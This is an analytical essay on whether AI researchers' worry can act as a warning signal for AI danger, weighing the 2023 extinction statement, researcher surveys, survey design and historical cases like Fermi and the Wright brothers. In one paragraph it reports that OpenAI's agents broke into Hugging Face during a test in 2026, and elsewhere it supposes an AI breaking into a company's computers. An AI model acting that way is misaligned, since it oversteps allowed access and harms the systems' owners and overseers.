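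One commenter thought agreement about AI could come much faster, through a "belief cascade". The commenter's example was early 2020, when offices closed sooner than some people expected. The evidence for closing them had been available for a while, but in the commenter's view, they closed when fear spread and people began to expect censure for not taking the virus seriously. Agreement about AI might also come suddenly and for odd reasons. Shah replied that he had already allowed for this. He had never imagined calm argument winning over the field, and expected compelling demonstrations to do it, though these might have little to do with the real reasons for worry.

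Granovetter's model can produce either pattern. His equation for it is

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have acted by round *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops when a round adds nobody. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, each round adds one person, so a hundred people need a hundred rounds. If researchers notice one another's views weekly, that takes nearly two years, and if they notice only at an annual conference, it takes a century. But suppose that ten people have a threshold of 0, thirty have a threshold of 5 and sixty have a threshold of 30. Ten speak in the first round, forty by the second and all hundred by the third.

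Speed matters if the definition of an alarm includes a deadline. If an alarm must raise worry within six months, a warning shot that persuades the field over five years doesn't count, even though it worked. With a ten-year deadline, nobody will be able to separate the warning shot's effect from that of everything else that happened in the meantime.

A cascade would easily pass the six-month test, but it is a poor guide to what researchers believe. When it becomes embarrassing to seem calm, researchers who are not worried have a reason to sound worried, and they may hide their doubts much as people in the smoke-filled room hid their fear.

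### Putting names on a list

People who suspect that their colleagues are privately worried can ask them all to say so at once. This was close to the stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Above it, the organisers wrote that experts could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many took those risks seriously. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they also hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme.

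Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had worried only in private. He said that even people in AI mistakenly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", which is an example of pluralistic ignorance.

The statement also spread roughly as Granovetter's model would suggest. The organisers first showed it to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, whose names made it easier for others to sign. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. By publication, more than 350 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and Meta's leaders had not signed.

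After that day, nobody in the field could reasonably think that only cranks talked about extinction. A nervous researcher could point to Hinton, Bengio or her own chief executive. In Grace's terms, their public concern was a better alarm than a technical result. She wrote in 2021 that hearing of Stephen Hawking's worry about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

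What each signer believed is much less clear. Within days of signing, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking about, and the headlines surprised him. Counting his signature as fear of extinction would have been a mistake, and the list doesn't show how many others read the sentence as he did.

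Hendrycks deliberately kept the statement vague and limited it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could all sign. He thought a long list of proposals would have diluted it. The open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, had over 1,000 signatures but few from the leading AI companies. Unlike a fire alarm, which signals people to leave the building, the 22-word statement called for no specific action. Signing it committed nobody to anything, which made it easier to sign but also made a signature weaker evidence of worry.

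Signing also did not reveal how soon people expected the danger, or why they had signed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether the threat was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic or the war in Ukraine. It also voiced suspicion that the industry's leaders wanted regulations that would entrench their power. A critic quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the warning "self-serving hype". That charge fits a chief executive better than Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google.

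Some researchers were unmoved by the names. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, respected many of the scientists who had signed, but titled his reply *Existential Risk?* and added, "I Don't Get It!" Others who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or feared their employer, and the list doesn't show which. Even if all 350 of the first signers had belonged to Shah's group of 2,000 top researchers, which they did not, they would have made up 17.5% of it, far short of his majority and McCluskey's 90%.

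The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, asked for more in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". Signing it shows a view about policy, which signing the 2023 sentence did not, but it is still unclear evidence of worry. One person might sign because she fears extinction, and another because he dislikes the idea of a few companies owning such machines. A third might fear extinction as much as the first but refuse to sign because he thinks a ban would be impossible to enforce.

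Comparing the two lists can't show whether researchers became more worried between 2023 and 2025, because both the signers and the statements were different. The later statement makes the end of the ban depend on what scientists think, without specifying which scientists or how many. Somebody would have to settle both questions before lifting the ban, just as they would before declaring that a fire alarm had rung.

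## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Surveys usually don't publish respondents' names, so a researcher who would never admit to her colleagues that AI frightens her can still say so in her answers. Surveys therefore reflect private belief more closely than open letters, which are signed publicly, but they don't quite measure the voiced worry that McCluskey's definition counts. They also reach people who were never asked to sign anything.

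In surveys, the share of AI researchers who count as worried is 3%, about half, or nearly everyone, depending on the question.

### The AI Impacts series

Katja Grace, who wrote "Beyond fire alarms", has led four surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts. For the latest, in December 2024, her team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

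The team asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question. Across the 1,489 answers to all three, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything.

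*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 respondents to a 2016 survey gave a median probability of 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In later surveys, a question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% in 2022 and 2023, and 10% in 2024.

The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion sound larger than it was. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% rises from 49% to 51%. AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results reported that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more, depending on the question, so that share may have risen by only one or two percentage points or by well over ten. The mean rose by only about two points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023.

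The timing is also odd if researchers respond quickly to events. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and hundreds of people signed the 22-word statement on extinction. Researchers moved their expected date for HLMI thirteen years closer, but their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment didn't change, then rose over the following fourteen months. Perhaps worry spreads through the field slowly, as Shah expected, or perhaps the rise had already begun in 2023 but didn't show because researchers gave round numbers.

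The share of respondents who wanted the field to give AI safety more priority rose earlier. It was 47% in 2016, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% in a later survey of machine-learning researchers, and by December 2024 it was 72%. But the 2021 paper defines safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which hardly anybody opposes. The question also asked about priority "relative to today". Safety research has grown a great deal since 2016, so a researcher who keeps giving the same answer may want far more of it than she once did.

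### Asking for one worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

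The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The 3,718 written answers were sorted by hand into categories, up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

That count is rather narrow because separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One of the "safety" answers was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". An answer could fall into several categories, so the five shares may overlap, but together they cover at most 12% of answers. Even on this broader count, only a small minority named anything like losing control of AI as their greatest worry.

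This is compatible with half of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, because a question about the greatest worry records only each respondent's top concern. If every researcher thought there was a 10% chance of extinction but worried more about misinformation, none would choose existential risk.

The AI Impacts survey respondents, who produced the alarming median, had much the same priorities. Asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, Portfolio reports. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%.

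The 87% is harder to reconcile because, if the two samples held the same views, at least 38% of researchers (87 + 51 − 100) would both think AI's benefits at least match its risks and give a 10% chance or more to extinction or something similar. Some may have been thinking of today's AI when they weighed the benefits and of much later machines when they gave a probability. Others may think the possible gains are large enough to match even that risk.

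Mixed feelings about AI are common among researchers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 40.9% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share who were simply positive. In the UCL survey itself, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

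### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, asking for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and leaves no room for researchers to describe risk in their own terms. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the surveys.

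In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She thinks they are informative anyway, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the answers prove them wrong. I find this persuasive, because even very inaccurate forecasts can show that a worry is common.

Grace has her own criticisms of the UCL survey. She says it chose its population in a way that wasn't transparent, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias (the error that arises when people who reply differ from those who don't), and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She also says its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for her 2023 survey.

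The 2026 paper has since answered some of this. It describes how the team built its list and explains that it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. The response rates depend on which responses are counted. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which includes everyone who started, but the 4,260 responses it analysed are 4.3% of those invited. Grace's 15% also includes people who entered only some answers, though 14% reached the last question. On any like-for-like count, Grace's 2023 survey had at least twice the response rate of the UCL survey, but her rate fell to 10% in 2024.

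A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. AI Impacts can answer this concern better than the UCL team can. Its invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, it paid respondents $50, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the final page. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so safety enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure. The UCL team did not pay respondents and acknowledges that some self-selection is likely.

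Other biases remain. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely than average to reply to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but those who replied gave higher odds of catastrophe, so the survey would understate the odds researchers give. Women were also less likely to reply, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

Both surveys mostly miss the people building the most powerful models. Over three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably under-represents the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the team sampled from. Interviews give some idea of the missing views. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind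 and Anthropic. One compared the odds of human extinction to a coin toss, and another put them at 10% or more. But Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the interviews, found participants through its own contacts and admits that the series over-represents members of safety teams, so there is still no good sample of the researchers Shah most wanted to convince.

### How much the wording matters

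AI Impacts worded its extinction question in three ways, which lets us measure the effect of wording. One version is about advances in AI in general, another limits this to the next hundred years, and the third is about humans being unable to control advanced AI. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the general one.

These two medians can't both be right as probabilities, because losing control is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, and extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them combined. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Mentioning a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine. The change in wording doubled the median, an increase as large as the one between 2023 and 2024.

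Karger and colleagues found a more extreme case in a 2023 experiment that Grace discusses. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than under ordinary wording. A reduction that large would turn a 5% estimate into roughly 1 in 20 million.

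Grace replies that someone who means one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that as far as she knows the effect has appeared only once. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't, which would be surprising if more thought made the risk look negligible. Her reply makes it unlikely that half the field means "practically zero", but it doesn't make the difference between 5% and 10% very meaningful.

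Respondents may also picture different disasters. Grace admits that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for humans permanently losing power. News coverage tends to mention only extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

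Even professional forecasters can misdescribe their own survey questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in an early report on its expert panel. The report gave 23% as the probability of a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. According to a forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out that the institute had not asked panellists for a probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute corrected the report.

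### Smaller and newer surveys

Several other surveys are too small or too different to settle the matter, but they help to show what people mean by worry.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces his question about when people should build AGI, which had four answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Like the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the question measures what people want done, not how much they fear extinction. Field also split the answers by career, which leaves few people in each group. With three equal groups of 37, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

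In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer, see how the others answered, and answer again. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the financial threshold, so an expert could think a catastrophe fairly likely and still consider extinction absurd. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, and 21% from cyberattacks and weapons development. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives 10% for catastrophic harm from AI over five years if developers add no more safeguards. The 10% can't be the total for the same question, because the total can't be lower than the chance from a single cause.

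The Delphi method is also awkward for detecting an alarm. Panellists learn how worried their colleagues are before they answer a second time, which can by itself end pluralistic ignorance. They might then report more worry even if AI hadn't changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to what is needed because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. In spring 2026 it repeated, for the first time, a question from the panel's opening round in summer 2025. It also asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. But most of the panel's questions are about the pace and effects of AI, and people who agree to make regular forecasts may not resemble the average researcher.

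Only one of these surveys is known to have questioned researchers after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. From 1 to 9 October, Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so at least one in ten respondents found the risk plausible and still expected AI to be good overall.

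Almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, apparently in the same poll. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts respondents had preferred a slower pace. This gap is the nearest thing to survey evidence that the events of 2026 alarmed researchers. Sampling error would not easily produce it, since the margin for 103 people is about ten points. But AI Impacts had asked a different question, namely which global pace would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. People who had just read about rogue agents may also have been keener to answer a poll about AI.

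*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), published in November, raises the same difficulty. In its survey, 33% of people who work with AI had a favourable view of its long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025. These figures are hard to compare because "practitioners" and "experts" are different groups. The public was also less favourable in the newer survey, at 10% against Pew's 17%. Optimism may have fallen among both the public and people who work with AI within two years, or the newer survey may have drawn more negative answers from everyone it asked.

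### Applying the rules

Suppose the alarm requires either half of researchers or McCluskey's 90% to be worried. The result depends on which answer counts as worry.

| Answer that counts as "worried" | Source | Share | Half? | 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | Portfolio | 51% | Yes | No |
| At least a 25% chance | Portfolio | 26% | No | No |
| Substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information | Portfolio | 83% | Yes | No |
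| A self-improving AI is at least somewhat plausible as a major risk within five years | Playtech | 64% | Yes | No |
| Risks outweigh benefits | O'Donovan and colleagues | 9% | No | No |
| Existential risk is the greatest worry | O'Donovan and colleagues | 3% | No | No |
| Names any worry about AI | O'Donovan and colleagues | about 97% | Yes | Yes |

The only answer that passes the 90% rule is nearly meaningless because it includes everyone who wrote down a worry, even the 1% whose greatest fear was that AI progress might stall.

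The 51% barely passes the majority rule, with a margin of error of about two and a half points. It would fail if the rule required "more than 10%" instead of "at least 10%", because the median was exactly 10% and so no more than half of the respondents can have given a higher figure. It's also unclear whether a researcher who estimates 10% is more worried than Brian Christian sounded, because Christian didn't give Wiblin a number.

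Asking researchers for their greatest worry is a poor way to test whether a majority fears extinction from AI. Even malicious use, the most common answer, got only a tenth of the responses. Extinction would have to replace almost every other concern as the top worry before half the field named it. The share naming it could also fall while researchers became more afraid of it, if their fear of losing their jobs grew even more.

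### What a before-and-after survey would need

None of these surveys can detect a fire alarm under a change rule, because that requires asking the same people the same question before and after the event.

Surveys that reach different people each time can show a change in opinion that never happened. Suppose half of all researchers are worried, and worried and calm researchers are equally likely to answer a survey. Then an AI breaks into a company's computers, which changes nobody's mind but makes worried researchers more likely to reply, so 13% of them now do, compared with 9% of the calm ones. In the next survey, about 59% of respondents will be worried, up from 50%.

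Surveying different samples can also hide how many researchers changed their answers. If the share giving at least 10% rises from 41% to 51%, a tenth of researchers may have moved above the threshold and none below it, or 30% may have moved above it and 20% below. Someone who went from 10% to 40% wouldn't affect the share, although a change rule is supposed to count people like her.

The wording, the order of the questions and the form of the answers must also stay the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard survey that adapted the AI Impacts question for the event's audience. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, far above the researchers' 5% in 2023. Most of the difference probably came from who chose to attend, but the organisers had also added a qualifying phrase and replaced free answers with ranges, so the exact share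 due to attendance can't be determined.

It takes two surveys before the event to show how much the panel's answers normally vary. Someone who writes 5% in March may write 10% in April without having changed her mind. If a third of the panel drifts up like this and a third drifts down, the event needs to move only a little over another sixth of the panel upwards for a majority to look more worried.

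The survey rounds also have to be frequent, because nobody knows when the event will come. The last two AI Impacts surveys were fourteen months apart, and the team published the latest results 21 months after collecting them. An alarm could have gone off and its effect faded in that time. The Forecasting Research Institute accidentally came close to a natural experiment when the research organisation METR published a new result for Anthropic's Mythos model while the institute's spring 2026 survey was open. Comparing answers from before and after that day would be informative, but people who answer late may differ from those who answer early, which is another reason to question each person twice.

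A good survey would also separate what researchers believe from the worries they voice. It could ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they have told colleagues so, and what share of their colleagues they expect would answer at least 10%. If many researchers privately gave at least 10% but guessed that few others would, that would be direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance. The institute's misreported 23% came from a question of this last kind, which asked experts to predict what other experts would say.

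Members of such a panel may think more about the danger because they are asked about it repeatedly, and some will drop out. Surveying a fresh sample alongside the panel in each round would help to reveal both effects. The panel need not be expensive. AI Impacts paid about $100,000 to some 2,000 respondents for one survey, or about $50 each. At that rate, the same total would pay 500 researchers to answer four times a year, with a margin of error of about four points.

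## Whether researchers' worry is a good guide to danger

Researchers can be calm even when danger is close, and they can also be frightened long before it arrives. Even with a perfect survey of how worried they are, we would still have to work out how well their worry indicates danger from AI.

### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose that ten out of 100 research fields are close to building something catastrophic, and that most researchers become alarmed in 70% of these dangerous fields and in 20% of the harmless ones. That makes seven true alarms and 18 false ones, so only 28% of alarms are true. Of the 75 fields without an alarm, three are dangerous, or 4%. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are nine times as many harmless fields as dangerous ones, even though each harmless field is less likely to have an alarm.

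The alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 28%, while calm lowers it to 4%. The alarm therefore changes what people should do only for precautions that become worthwhile somewhere between 4% and 28%. If a precaution is worth taking at a 2% chance of danger, people should take it even while everyone is calm. The alarm isn't enough to justify a precaution that is worth taking only at 50% or above.

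As with any evidence, the conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. The same alarm should raise one person's estimate from 1% to about 3% and another's from 50% to 78%. These two people could agree that the alarm had rung and on how reliable it was, and still want opposite policies.

Several things could make the detector worse. The rates below are invented, like the original ones.

| What goes wrong | Rings if danger is near | Rings if it isn't | Danger, given an alarm | Danger, given silence |
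|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original example) | 70% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| Researchers forecast badly | 50% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| The best-informed people are missing | 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Worried people are over-represented | 70% | 40% | 16% | 5% |
| Pressure to sound calm silences half of all alarms | 35% | 10% | 28% | 7% |
| Pressure to sound worried sets off half of the silent cases | 85% | 60% | 14% | 4% |

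The last two rows show opposite effects of pressure on researchers. If pressure suppresses true and false alarms equally, an alarm that is still raised is as strong evidence of danger as before, but silence is less reassuring. If researchers are under pressure to sound worried, an alarm is weaker evidence of danger, while silence remains as reassuring as before.

Nobody knows the real rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can score forecasters on AGI, because it is a one-time event that hasn't happened. Some forecasters have good records on short-term, precise questions, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on a certain test by a certain year, but they may still be bad at distant, vague ones.

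### Builders as forecasters

People who build AI know what current systems can do and where the work is stuck, but forecasting is a separate skill. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI researchers have the first kind of expertise and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have the second. There is no evidence about which matters more for AGI. The review cites an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

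Experts have also been worse than forecasters at predicting test scores. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the forecasters badly underestimated progress and that experts underestimated it even more.

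Underestimating AI progress should lead researchers to miss alarms, since someone who expects slow progress has little reason to worry yet. But these errors are about test scores, and a researcher could underestimate the scores while overestimating how dangerous the systems that achieve them would be.

The historical record seems to differ from Yudkowsky's accounts of Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, the two examples he uses to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough can't foresee it.

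*Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur Wright as writing that, when the brothers left Kitty Hawk in 1901, he predicted that men would sometime fly, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". In a 1908 speech in Paris, he said he had predicted fifty years, which is about the same, since he was 34 when he made the prediction. Orville later remembered it as a thousand years. All three versions are recollections, so the exact number doesn't deserve much weight.

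At the time, the Wright brothers had just spent a miserable summer among mosquitoes with a glider that produced too little lift, and were nearly ready to give up aeronautics, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. Then a friend invited them to address a society of engineers. Wilbur reviewed all their work to prepare the speech, in which he suggested that the published lift tables they had relied on were wrong. They built a wind tunnel to check, and by mid-December had found that the tables were largely right and that the error lay in a coefficient engineers had trusted for almost 150 years.

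Wilbur made his forecast at the low point of a bad season, and within about four months the brothers had removed a main cause of the trouble. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that builders judge the distance to a goal by how hard the work feels at the time. It also suggests that the people inside a project may learn of progress well before anyone else. Two years before the first powered flight, the brothers were confident in their new figures, some of them written on scraps of wallpaper in Dayton. A survey of other aviation experts would have missed these figures.

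### Fermi's 10 per cent

The Fermi story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recorded it on tape about twenty years later. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he wanted physicists to keep quiet about fission because it might lead to bombs, and that he asked Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi so. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, and Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

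Yudkowsky restated Fermi's 10 per cent chance that a chain reaction was possible as 90 per cent confidence that it was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but the restatement makes Fermi sound surer than he did in the original. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the online supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses the 10 per cent figure.

Fermi also didn't hold this view for long. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, reports that a science writer quoted him in a news release dated 24 February 1939, only weeks after "Nuts!", as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. By mid-March the physicists at Columbia University, including Fermi, estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Over the following months he and Szilard tested whether uranium and water could sustain one.

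The story is better evidence that researchers' worry may not match their beliefs. Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Anyone judging the danger by how worried Fermi sounded would have put it far below the 10 per cent he gave when Rabi pressed him.

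Szilard did sound worried, but he was not a reliable guide to the danger either. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared its consequences from the start. For the next five years he pursued the wrong elements, including beryllium, which looked promising because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. British physicists thought his proposed reactions were unworkable, and Weart notes that they were right. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, German chemists found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and hurriedly cancelled his letter.

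Someone who relied on Szilard would have heard five years of warnings about reactions that could not work, and then none just as other scientists found one that could. But he was right about the most important point, that physicists should prepare before they were sure. According to Weart, Szilard predicted as early as 1935 that many people would think it too soon to act until it was too late.

A few famous cases like these can't supply the missing rates for the detector.

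### Those who know most

If the best evidence about AI is inside a few companies, too few people may have seen it to affect a survey. Suppose 20 researchers in a field of 1,000 know about an alarming unpublished result. Even if all 20 go from unworried to very worried, the share who are worried rises by two percentage points. Surveys of published authors would probably miss many of them, since the leading companies now publish less.

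Insiders may also be unable to say what they know. Scott Aaronson, writing while he worked at OpenAI, asked whether a six-month pause would change the company's plans. He said he didn't know, and that he would be "prohibited from telling" if he did.

We could give more weight to experts who know more, but it isn't clear which knowledge should count. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Those who knew more about safety tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

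The links Field found between familiarity with safety ideas and concern about AI are modest, though he calls them strong. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one, the largest of the 15 correlations he reports between safety ideas and beliefs is −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking we can always turn AI off. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers to that question. It was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 77% thought so, though most of the sample barely knew what instrumental convergence was. Field's abstract understates how many people knew of the idea. It says only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

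The link could have several explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry because the arguments are good. Or people who are already worried may read more about safety, just as people who believe in astrology know more about star signs than sceptics do. Some researchers may also read up on safety because people keep asking them about it. A commenter in the forecasting competition that Ought ran on Rohin Shah's question suggested that this happens to prominent researchers, and Shah said he hadn't considered it.

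Selection certainly affected Field's sample. Most of his safety researchers came from the fellowship programme on which he did the study, and people who think there is no danger rarely take up such a fellowship. The safety researchers were only about a tenth of the sample but were far more concerned than everybody else.

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for him to conclude that the warnings had worked. If sceptics were calm only because they hadn't heard the arguments, reading a clear account by Stuart Russell might have moved them more. But participants spent less than five minutes reading, and only 87 people got past that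 part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Among the survey's 111 respondents, people who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool, were more likely to think AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation was 0.28, about as strong as the strongest correlations for knowledge of safety ideas. So a sceptic can cite the survey as evidence that people who understand machine learning are calm, and a worrier can cite it as evidence that people who understand the dangers are not.

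### Jobs, money and reputation

Researchers at an AI company may lose money, friends and interesting work if the company slows down, so they have a motive to sound calm, and perhaps to feel calm. In 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris faced a similar temptation when Szilard's circle asked them to hold back their fission results. The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard's friends were, but if they kept quiet and others published, they would lose the credit and might have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. They also objected to secrecy on principle, so it's hard to say how much the money mattered.

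Some people gain by sounding worried. A safety organisation can attract donors, an academic who warns of extinction gets invitations, and a company can make its product seem more powerful by calling it dangerous. Aaronson noticed that the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have applied only to work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. That seemed designed to hold OpenAI back while its competitors caught up, and Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, was starting one of those competitors.

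Researchers concerned about their reputation may express worry or withhold it, depending on which group they want to be associated with. Aaronson described two groups who wanted to slow AI down. One feared misinformation, entrenched bias and the power of technology companies, and the other feared a superintelligence that would destroy all life. Several well-known members of the first group refused to sign the letter because signing would lend respectability to the second, so their refusal was not evidence that AI didn't worry them.

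A warning or reassurance is stronger evidence when the speaker stands to lose by giving it, though a speaker who stands to gain may still be right. If the head of a safety charity announced that the danger had passed and closed the charity, that would be stronger evidence of safety than another reassuring interview with an AI company's chief executive.

### Worry that people copy or manage

Suppose that each researcher has a 70% chance of becoming worried if danger is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. If three of them become worried independently, the chance that danger is near rises from 10% to 83%. If the others are worried only because the first is, the chance is 28%, the same as with one worried researcher, no matter how many others there are.

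Researchers' judgments about AI danger are only partly independent, and the degree of independence is hard to measure. Eminent signatories made it easier for others to sign the 2023 statement on extinction, so its 350 signatures can't be treated as 350 separate judgments. People also copy each other's lack of worry, so a count of unworried researchers has the same problem.

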